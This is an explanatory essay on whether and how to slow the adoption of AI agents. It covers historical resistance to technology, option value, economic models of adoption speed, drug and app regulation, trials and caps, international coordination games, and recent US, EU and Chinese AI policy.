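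In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology doesn't automatically enrich most people, and that British workers gained broadly only once they had unions and the vote. They think resistance influences which machines employers build and who gets the profits. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* makes a similar argument about the present. It blames slow wage growth on employers' power over workers and argues that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position.

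The timing of British wage growth is a problem for Acemoglu and Johnson's account. Wages started to rise faster around 1840, but most working men in the towns got the vote only in 1867 and farm laborers only in 1884. Allen argues that wages sped up because factories had by then accumulated enough capital to raise the demand for labor. The telephone operators are also a problem for Acemoglu and Johnson's account, because the next generation of women did well without having won anything.

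The docks fit Acemoglu and Johnson's account best. Containers spread and trade grew, while the union secured part of the gains for its members. The Locomotive Acts fit Mokyr's account better, since they delayed a useful technology and did little for workers. The opponents in these cases differed in what they asked for as well as in how much power they had. The dockworkers of 1960 asked for money and security in return for accepting the machines, so employers and customers could still benefit.

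### The machines that nobody remembers

These cases may make resistance look less successful than it was. Historians are more likely to remember machines that spread, which left behind factories, fortunes and museums, than machines that were never built, which may have left only a rejected patent. Suppose workers resisted 100 machines and stopped 50. If historians remember 40 of the machines that spread but only 5 of those that didn't, resistance will seem to have failed in 40 of the 45 cases they remember, or 89 percent.

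Some successful limits also go unnoticed because they have become ordinary. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own gasoline since 1949, so every gas station there needs attendants. Few histories of technology mention the ban, although it has lasted more than twice as long as the Red Flag Act's requirement that someone walk ahead of a locomotive. The Red Flag Act is famous because it sounds ridiculous, and opponents of regulation retell its story with the wrong date.

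The bias could make resistance look either less wise or wiser than it was. If people mostly stopped dangerous or useless machines, counting the forgotten cases would make resistance look wiser as well as more successful. If they stopped useful ones, the forgotten cases would include large losses that nobody noticed. To settle this, historians would need a list of machines that people opposed at the time, chosen regardless of what happened later, rather than more famous examples, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

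### From muscle and routine to judgment

Threshing machines and telephone switches each did one task. A displaced operator could become a typist because the switch couldn't type, and the later generations of women who did well after the switch found work in occupations it had not automated. An AI agent that learns to process insurance claims may also be able to schedule appointments, keep accounts and answer customers, which are the jobs a claims clerk would naturally look for next. If agents enter many office occupations at once, the history is less reassuring.

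Speed matters for the same reason. AT&T had to install equipment in each exchange, which took two to three years of preparation, whereas a company can give an AI agent to thousands of employees in a day. But the company still has to reorganize its work, and a regulator or a wary customer can slow it down. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that each city's switch was more abrupt than most automation today, since a local exchange could go from operators to dial in minutes. The switch to dial also affected a much smaller share of all jobs than AI could.

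Routine work and work that needs judgment are less different than they sound. Croppers judged by eye and touch how closely to shear a cloth, yet a machine replaced them because customers found its cloth good enough. Much office work that seems to need judgment, such as checking whether a form is complete, is routine. But customers could inspect the cloth, whereas a family refused benefits often can't tell whether the decision was sound, so competition and complaints will correct bad decisions more slowly than bad cloth.

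The early evidence on AI also shows the opposite pattern from the telephone case. Automation hurt experienced telephone operators, while young women found other jobs. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that AI has so far hurt young workers and spared experienced ones. Irwin and Brown report that entry-level postings in industries that use AI widely were 3 to 8 percent below their recent average in the year to June 2026. Guarantees like the dockworkers' wouldn't help here, because they protect people who already have a job. A law against layoffs wouldn't help either, and it might discourage employers from hiring beginners.

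An agency that stops hiring beginners will also find it harder to keep people who can check its software. Reserving some easy claims for trainees would protect the skill of checking and a few jobs, though the public would have to pay for the slower work.

Everyone else's prospects depend largely on whether other employers are hiring. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to spend revenue from AI's gains on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown. Voth drew a similar lesson from the Swing riots in an interview with the American Economic Association, arguing that societies should adopt productive technology but support the people it displaces. Both proposals would let employers keep using the machines, and governments would need to collect enough of the gains to fund the new jobs or other support.

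## What does delay cost, and when is it worth the price?

Some past limits on machines, such as Britain's Locomotive Acts, kept people from a useful technology for years. Whether delaying AI agents would be worthwhile depends on what people could learn in the meantime and how easily they could undo a mistake.

Suppose a benefits agency is considering an agent system that has a 90 percent chance of being sound. A sound system is worth $10 million a year for ten years, while an unsound one provides no benefit and causes a permanent loss of $150 million.

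| Choice | Calculation ($ million) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 | 75 |
| Wait a year and learn whether the system is sound | 0.9 × 90 | 81 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 150 | 66 |
| Adopt now, if stopping the harm would cost only 10 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 | 89 |

Waiting costs the agency $9 million on average, because it gives up a year of using a system that is probably sound. Finding out whether the system is sound is worth $15 million, because it removes a one-in-ten chance of losing $150 million. So delay is worthwhile when the harm is hard to undo and the agency learns something by waiting. If either condition fails, the agency is better off adopting now.

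Delay is also worthwhile only if testing catches enough unsound systems, and does so fairly quickly. If a year of testing exposes a share q of unsound systems, waiting is worth 66 + 15q, which is better than adopting now only if q is above 0.6. Even with a perfect test, waiting more than 20 months would lose more than it saved.

The example assumes that somebody knows the odds, that money can measure a family's loss, and that no rival gains from the agency's delay. It also assumes that the system becomes obsolete on a fixed date. If its ten useful years began whenever the agency adopted it, waiting would only postpone the benefits, so delay would cost less.

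### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is economists' term for the gain from postponing a hard-to-reverse choice until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. In the agency's case, the option value is $15 million, which is how much more waiting is worth with learning than without it.

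Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) shows that option value is never negative but that waiting can still be a mistake. If the agency needed two years to learn the truth, the knowledge would still be worth $15 million, but waiting would be worth only $72 million, less than adopting now. People who defend a delay because it "keeps our options open" therefore also need to show that the value of those options exceeds the cost of waiting.

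Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish knowledge that research can provide from knowledge that only use can provide. An oil company, for example, can't find out whether there is oil under the seabed without drilling a well. The argument for some use is stronger when there is no other way to learn. Agents involve both kinds. Researchers can test in a mock store whether a shopping agent favors sponsored products, but they can't learn in a laboratory how many families will ignore a letter from an automated benefits office.

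Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. A month of untreated pain can't be undone, and neither can a year without a faster benefits service. Supporters of delay therefore have to show that the harm they fear is larger or harder to repair than the loss from waiting. This is easy to show when a family loses its home after a wrongful refusal, but hard when someone receives sneakers they didn't want.

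Another weakness is that the argument can justify one more year of waiting every year, since there is always more to learn. A government can guard against this by stating at the start which finding would end the wait.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology easily while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. He added, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

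In the agency's case, stopping the harm might cost $10 million in the first year, while the caseworkers are still there, and far more in the tenth. The dilemma is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but equally a reason to doubt early rules, because rule-makers know the least at that stage.

Collingridge's solution was to choose technologies whose mistakes are cheap to find and correct. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, low fixed costs, and small decisions that people keep reviewing. An agency following his advice would use two suppliers rather than one, own its records, and avoid a ten-year contract. It would pay more per case so that it could change course later.

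*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the assumptions behind the dilemma, including the idea that knowledge comes only later. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge himself thought people could avoid big mistakes by studying earlier decisions of the same kind. Michigan's system, for example, treated unanswered letters as proof of fraud, so people can learn to avoid that rule without waiting for an AI agent to wrong thousands of families. Genus and Stirling also criticize Collingridge for not saying how the people affected would gain any influence over the decision.

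### How fast should a risky technology spread?

Option value usually concerns a single yes-or-no choice, but a technology spreads gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modeled an economy in which each industry can switch to a faster-growing technology that may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If the initial chance of a disaster is μ₀ and a harmful technology would reveal itself at a rate of λ a year, the chance still remaining after t quiet years is

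$$\mu(t) = \frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t} + 1 - \mu_0}$$

In the paper's example, μ₀ is 20 percent and λ is 0.05, so the remaining chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Half the industries using the technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce with it. The best policy is to start with the least dangerous industries and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

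Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should be adopted more slowly, because they assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future so rich that a few years' delay matters less. When they instead assume damage smaller than the value of the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

In this model, companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. If the benefits agency had to pay only $30 million of the $150 million loss, adopting now would be worth $87 million to it and waiting would be worth $81 million, even though waiting is better for society as a whole. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that vary by industry or, more simply, barring the technology from the most dangerous uses until a set date and allowing it elsewhere. For agents, that could mean letting them shop but having humans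 make any decision to refuse benefits.

The figure of forty years is a poor guide to policy on agents. The numbers are illustrative, and the model treats harm as a single disaster, whereas agents' mistakes are mostly small and frequent. The model also assumes that people learn equally fast however little they use the technology. If people learn more from using it than from waiting, very slow adoption also slows learning.

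Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both kinds of learning. They recommend a cap on how much a company can expand a technology in each period, which the regulator raises or lowers as evidence arrives. They prove that this cap gives the public the best guaranteed result when companies may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than the public does. A company that privately learns of a danger can still go slower than the cap, which helps the public too. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure a technology's scale and enforce the cap. That is realistic for the number of benefit claims an agency automates, but much less so for agents that people run on their own computers.

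In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) takes the more extreme case of an AI that raises living standards by 10 percent a year but might kill everyone, and asks how long people should use it. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. In his model, people should keep using the AI while that multiple is below the ratio of the growth rate to the annual risk. With a 1 percent risk the ratio is 10, so they should continue. With a 2 percent risk it is 5, so they should stop at once.

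How long people in the model should run the AI at a 1 percent annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Under one standard assumption, they would run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another, they would stop after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance. They accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives. But nobody in the model learns anything over time, so it can't show whether a pause for research would be worthwhile. It also concerns powerful AI in general, and an agent that handles insurance claims doesn't threaten human survival. The lesson for decisions about agents is that small changes in assumptions can reverse the answer, and that people with little money may reasonably accept risks that richer people would refuse.

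### Phones, drugs and apps

Economists have measured what some delays cost. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, studied two services that American regulators and courts held up. He estimated how many people would buy each service at different prices, including the price at which nobody would. Voice mail from telephone companies cost about $8 a month, and on his most cautious estimate demand would have vanished at about $13. With 16 million subscribers, the yearly gain to consumers was therefore about

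$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 16\text{ million} \times (\$13 - \$8) \times 12 = \$480\text{ million}$$

Hausman's preferred estimate was $1.27 billion. The delay to mobile phones cost far more. The technology was ready in the early 1970s, but service began only in 1983 because the Federal Communications Commission couldn't decide which companies should provide it. Hausman put the delay at seven to ten years and its total cost to consumers at close to $100 billion. The Commission was choosing among companies rather than investigating a danger, so it learned little from the delay.

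In a comment published with the paper, the economist Ariel Pakes agreed that the losses were large but trusted Hausman's rough calculations more than his statistical model, which relied on guesses about how people would behave at prices nobody had charged. Pakes also noted that Hausman hadn't asked whether the delay had any benefits, such as preventing one company from dominating the market.

Drug approval is a harder case because delay can protect people. From 1962, American law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of drugs with a new active chemical fell from about 42 a year before the law to 16 a year afterwards. Using the size of the drug market before 1962, he predicted about 41 a year without the law, so he attributed the entire drop to the law. He concluded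 that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

Britain's experience supports part of this, since America introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain just before the law and about half as many in the late 1960s. But Peltzman's calculation left out drug safety and relied largely on what people had been willing to pay for earlier drugs. A critique published by the Cato Institute argues that buyers in a free drug market are badly informed, citing Latin America, where rules were looser and companies made bigger claims and disclosed fewer hazards. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed 3,443 drug products from before 1962, it judged 1,051 ineffective, so doctors' purchases were a poor guide to what worked. Peltzman reached the same conclusion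 when he used expert ratings instead, but the size of the loss remains uncertain.

Europe's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, is closer to the rules now proposed for agents. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. The study estimated that consumers would benefit about a third less from apps in the long run, but it didn't put a value on the privacy people gained. Nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed, so even a rule that mostly deters bad apps will stop some good ones. A registration rule for agents could have the same effect on small developers, even if it imposed no formal delay.

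### Thalidomide and asbestos

Caution at the FDA kept thalidomide off the American market. The drug went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence, including about nerve damage that a British doctor had reported. The German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961, after it had caused severe deformities in babies in dozens of countries. More than 10,000 such babies were born worldwide, but only 17 in the United States, where the American company had given out samples.

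Peltzman points out that the FDA kept thalidomide out under the old law, so the case doesn't prove that the stricter 1962 law did more good than harm. It does show how much harm a 14-month wait can prevent. But America learned of the danger largely because other countries were using the drug. If every country had waited and done no further tests, none would have known more about the drug in 1961 than in 1960.

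Governments waited for more proof of harm from asbestos while people went on using it. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm from its dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last common type in 1999. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), by the European Environment Agency, cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965, when the link to a deadly cancer was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993 would have avoided about 34,000 deaths and illnesses and roughly €19 billion in costs.

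Asbestos can take decades to cause cancer, so a one-year trial would have missed the danger. By the time the deaths were obvious, the material was in millions of buildings. Some harms from agents, such as the loss of skilled staff, could also take years to appear. But thalidomide and asbestos are famous because they were disasters. Nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for good drugs, but a fair count would include them too.

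### What would slower agents cost?

Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. Workers resolved 15 percent more problems an hour with the assistant, and beginners gained the most. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in occupations that AI was likely to affect. They found that AI users saved about 3 percent of their working time, with no detectable effect on pay or hours.

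In 2025, the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. METR described a follow-up in February 2026 in which returning programmers took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Many programmers had declined to do tasks without AI, which probably hid some of its benefit. Agents can now do much longer tasks alone than they could during these studies, so these figures probably understate what a delay would cost now.

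Pay for labor in the United States totals about $18 trillion a year. If agents could help with a tenth of that work, a one-year ban would cost roughly $54 billion at the Danish rate and $270 billion at the customer support rate, or 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the economy. The tenth is a guess, and a larger share would mean a larger loss.

However, most limits would cost much less than a ban. The gains in these studies came mainly from people working with AI, which a human approval rule would still allow. For the agency with 8,000 decisions a day, six-minute reviews would require 100 reviewers at $400 a day each, which comes to $5 per decision, or about $10 million a year. The agency could save no more than that by dropping the reviews. If the software saves more than six minutes of drafting per case, the agency is still better off than it was without software. A shopper can approve a purchase in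 a few seconds.

### Trials, caps and expiry dates

During a moratorium on a use of AI, people can learn about that use only from research or from other places. Legislators will learn little from New Jersey's one-year freeze on new electronic shelf labels, for example, unless someone studies prices in stores that already have them.

A trial is better when only use can reveal the problem. Suppose the benefits agency introduces the $10-million-a-year system in a tenth of its offices for one year. A sound system yields 1 in the trial year and 90 afterwards, while an unsound one causes a tenth of the damage before the agency stops it:

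$$0.9 \times 91 - 0.1 \times 15 = 80.4$$

That is almost as good as waiting and learning without using the agents at all (81), and much better than a moratorium in which nobody learns anything (66). The best trial is the smallest one that would reveal the fault.

Trials work best when the people who go first are chosen at random. Mexico's Progresa program, which started in 1997, paid poor mothers if their children attended school and clinics. The government began payments in 320 randomly chosen communities in 1998 and in 186 others more than a year later, so that researchers could measure the program's effects by comparing the two groups. A government that can't introduce an AI agent everywhere at once could also choose at random where to start, at almost no extra cost.

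Trials needn't be slow, either. In 2020 drug companies tested Covid-19 vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers within months, partly by running steps in parallel and manufacturing doses before they knew the results. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval had unprecedented net benefits.

But trials miss rare harms. Even if 300 cases show no serious error, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent. To show that an error occurs in fewer than one case in 100,000, the agency would need about 300,000 cases without one. At 800 a day, a tenth of its workload, that would take a year and a half. A trial also has to measure the right thing. Medicare's pilot has shown that patients get fewer treatments, but not whether they needed the ones they didn't get. To find out, independent doctors would have to review a sample of refusals.

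| Limit | What people learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Only what research or other places reveal | People go without a system that may be sound |
| Randomized trial | How often the system errs compared with the old one | Misses rare and slow harms |
| Cap on scale or spending | How the system behaves in limited use | Hard to tell what caused a result without a comparison group |
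| Expiry date | Nothing by itself | Legislators can renew or drop the rule without evidence |

Caps make up for some of what trials miss by limiting the damage from undiscovered faults. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try a technology within set limits, when regulators know less than companies do. In practice, people have often judged sandboxes by how much they help companies. Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche (2020) found that firms in Britain's financial sandbox raised about 15 percent more capital after entering it, but that does not show whether their customers were better off.

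An expiry date forces legislators to decide again, but they may do so carelessly. When 16 surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, Congress extended them briefly and then made 14 of them permanent.

It also matters whether the restriction or the permission expires. Kentucky's rule requiring a driver in the heaviest trucks ended on a fixed date whether or not anyone had shown that driverless trucks were safe, so their makers only had to wait. If a permission expires, the companies that want to keep it have a reason to produce the evidence. A state could let an agency automate a tenth of its benefit decisions for two years, raise the cap if independent checks find few errors, and end the permission if the agency doesn't publish the results.

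## Can one country slow down without losing ground to others?

A government can test AI agents to handle benefits in a tenth of its offices and stop if they fail, but it can't make other countries wait for the results. Opponents of limits therefore argue that a cautious country will fall behind.

Suppose a country requires its banks, insurers and software firms to keep a person in charge of every important decision, and a rival does not. The rival's firms charge less and win customers abroad. AI developers move closer to those customers, skilled people follow, and the revenue pays for better models. If delegating decisions to AI agents raised the rival's growth by one percentage point a year, its economy would be about 10 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and more than 20 percent larger after twenty. The rival could afford a stronger military and would have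 more say over technical standards. The cautious country might have to buy AI agents from abroad on terms it did not set, and so lose the control it had tried to keep.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that leading economies pulled ahead less by inventing major technologies than by spreading them widely. Limits on everyday use could therefore set a country back more than losing its lead in invention. But the spread took decades and depended on training enough ordinary engineers, so a two-year delay in automating a few kinds of decisions is unlikely to determine which country leads. Britain's car industry, for example, started late but eventually caught up.

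### When would both countries hold back?

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to limit agents. Without limits, a country loses $2 billion a year to agents' mistakes. If only one country has limits, it loses $3 billion of business to the other. The table shows A's result and then B's, in billions of dollars, compared with a world where both have limits.

| | B limits agents | B doesn't |
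|---|---|---|
| **A limits agents** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **A doesn't** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

A and B are each better off without limits, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop their limits and lose $2 billion each, although each would be better off if both kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B doesn't help, because A would still gain $1 billion by breaking its own. The countries need inspections and a penalty of more than $1 billion for cheating.

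Now suppose that only $1 billion of the lost business reaches the other country, perhaps because moving is expensive.

| | B limits agents | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits agents** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **A doesn't** | −1, −3 | −2, −2 |

A now prefers to keep its limits unless B drops its own. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these numbers, A should keep its limits if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, so inspections could be enough without a penalty.

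If a country loses no business by adopting a limit, it saves $2 billion whatever other countries do. Much of the dispute is about which of these three cases a particular limit belongs to.

### Which limits cost a country business?

The United States can't lose its food benefits program to a country that decides claims faster. Requiring caseworkers to sign refusals makes the program more expensive and loses the agent's developer some sales, but the developer can still sell the same product elsewhere. The requirement doesn't apply to the armed forces, which buy and test their own systems.

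A ban on shopping or office agents could indirectly weaken a country's AI industry, because developers improve agents by seeing how they fail in use, and customers' fees help pay for new models. Requiring approval for large purchases would do much less damage because people could keep using the agents.

Trading moves abroad more easily, since investors can often place the same order in another country. Sweden taxed share trades made through Swedish brokers, and in 1986 it doubled the tax to 2 percent for a purchase and sale combined. Umlauf found in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock Market* (1993) that 60 percent of trading in the eleven most active Swedish shares then moved to London. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991. Britain charges 0.5 percent on purchases of British companies' shares wherever the buyer is, and still collects billions of pounds a year.

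Bitcoin mining, which needs cheap electricity but no local customers, moved even faster. When China banned it in 2021, the country's estimated share of world mining fell from almost half to zero within months, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, while the American share rose to about 35 percent. Some Chinese miners had only gone into hiding, and by early 2022 China's estimated share was back to about a fifth. Atkins cited FTX when he warned that strict regulators push technology offshore, and his warning fits this case well.

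Data protection rules had a more mixed effect. The EU's GDPR covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU, so a company that wants European customers can't avoid the law by leaving Europe. Large companies stayed, but *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that investment in young European technology firms fell relative to investment in American ones.

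Italy came closest to a national ban on an AI product. Its data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for four weeks. OpenAI also added age checks and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. The block did little lasting economic damage, partly because people could evade it.

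A limit is hardest to escape when it depends on where the customer lives rather than where the company is based. For example, a country can require human review of every loan refusal to its residents, whether the lender is local or foreign. By contrast, a cap that applies only to local brokers' AI agents may send orders abroad, and a pause on building models gives developers a reason to build them elsewhere.

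### Do large markets export their rules?

A cautious country can also gain influence. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that companies often follow EU rules worldwide when the European market is too valuable to leave and running two versions of a product costs more than running one. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the GDPR, the EU's new privacy law, to consumers everywhere. Facebook instead moved the accounts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company to its American one, which put them beyond the law.

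A rule requiring human approval is easy to limit to one market. Meta could change a setting so that Muse needs approval for every purchase in Germany but not in Texas. Rules about how developers train or test a model are more likely to spread to other markets, because training a separate model for each one is expensive.

### What China limits

China, which American opponents of limits often point to, has its own rules for AI agents. In May 2026 three government bodies issued guidelines that promote agents while stressing safety and control, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). They call for separating decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorization, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them,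 according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and can require registration, testing and recalls. Office and entertainment agents are mostly left to self-regulation.

China has more detailed rules for payments and government offices. In August, a state-backed payments association guided by the central bank issued "know your agent" guidelines meant to reduce unauthorized purchases (Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026)). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) warn government agencies against careless adoption and urge lower levels of government to use the same systems as higher levels.

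China's older laws are firmer. Its personal information law, in force since November 2021, lets people refuse decisions that seriously affect them if a company makes them only by automated means. The law also forbids unreasonable price differences based on automated profiling, and the US Congress has not passed a comparable national rule. Since October 2024, program traders in China's stock markets have had to report to the exchange before they start trading.

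China is still promoting rapid adoption of agents. The government wants agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate above 70 percent by 2027, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The May guidelines mostly set goals for later rules, and there is little public evidence of enforcement. China also protects its agent companies. It blocked a foreign takeover of Manus weeks before the guidelines appeared, according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

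The United States would not be alone in requiring shopping agents to let the customer make the final decision. But China's rules are not evidence that China would match a U.S. pause on advanced AI.

### The fight over American state laws

President Trump and his allies have cited competition with China as a reason for pre-emption, a national law or order that overrides state laws. A company that must follow fifty sets of rules spends more on lawyers, which startups can least afford. Carrier Management reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have called for national standards.

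In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, after opposition from state officials in both parties. By November, Republicans were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and Trump wanted it in the annual defense bill.

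In a letter on November 25, attorneys general from 32 states, three territories and the District of Columbia warned of "disastrous consequences" if Congress blocked state laws without national standards to replace them (NAAG, 2025). Colorado's attorney general wrote separately that a strong federal law could properly override state rules in most areas, and that his own state's law imposed unnecessary costs on some employers (Weiser, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*). The cost of complying with fifty sets of state rules is a good reason to have one national set, but the national rules could be strict or lenient.

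Congress left the moratorium out, and on December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he used it to create a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" rules. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

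The main test so far is Colorado, whose 2024 law would have required companies to manage the risk of AI discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May, before any ruling, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one. From January 2027, companies must tell people when AI influences an important decision about them, and people who are turned down can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Federal pressure may have hastened the change, but Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had already called for a revision.

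Elsewhere the order has deterred few legislators. States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The leading bill in Congress is now the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group criticized an early version, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan now wants stricter state laws to survive even in those areas. The bill keeps state rules for businesses that use AI, so Georgia could still require a clinician to review refusals of care. Such a rule has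 little bearing on competition with China, since no Chinese insurer is competing for Georgia's patients.

### Europe's postponement

The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, largely to help European companies compete. More than 40 of them, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. The European Commission refused at first. In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for a pause on the high-risk rules, and in November the Commission proposed one. It also pointed out that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Digital rights groups and unions objected that the wider package weakened people's protections to suit industry.

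The postponed duties had never applied, so complying with them can't have put Europe behind the United States in AI. Companies may have held back because they expected the duties, but Draghi himself also blamed scarce venture capital, expensive energy and a divided market in his 2024 report on competitiveness. A delay fixes none of those problems, though it saves companies money for a while. It also leaves job and loan applicants without the new protections for longer.

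### Pausing without China

On September 12, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind said they supported a coordinated slowdown in AI development (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). Their position fits the assurance game, in which each side holds back if the others do, although a slowdown could also protect the leading companies from newcomers.

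Trump rejected the idea the next day. He accepted that there could be some guardrails, but said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). If the winner gains that much, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma and can put little trust in each other's promises to slow down.

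Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the opposite policy on September 23. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some existing models arguably fit that description already, so the ban could cover more than its name suggests.

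Employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the current Congress (Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026)). Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach" (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)).

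To address the objection about China, the bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Sanders had taken a similar approach in March with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws.

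The competitiveness argument is much stronger against a development pause than against human review of benefit refusals. Developers can build models in many countries, and a rival that kept going might gain an advantage in cyberattacks or weapons. Supporters of a pause reply that being first is no advantage if the winner can't control what it has built. If both governments believed that, each would have a reason to stop even if the other continued. The central disagreement is therefore about how dangerous the technology is.

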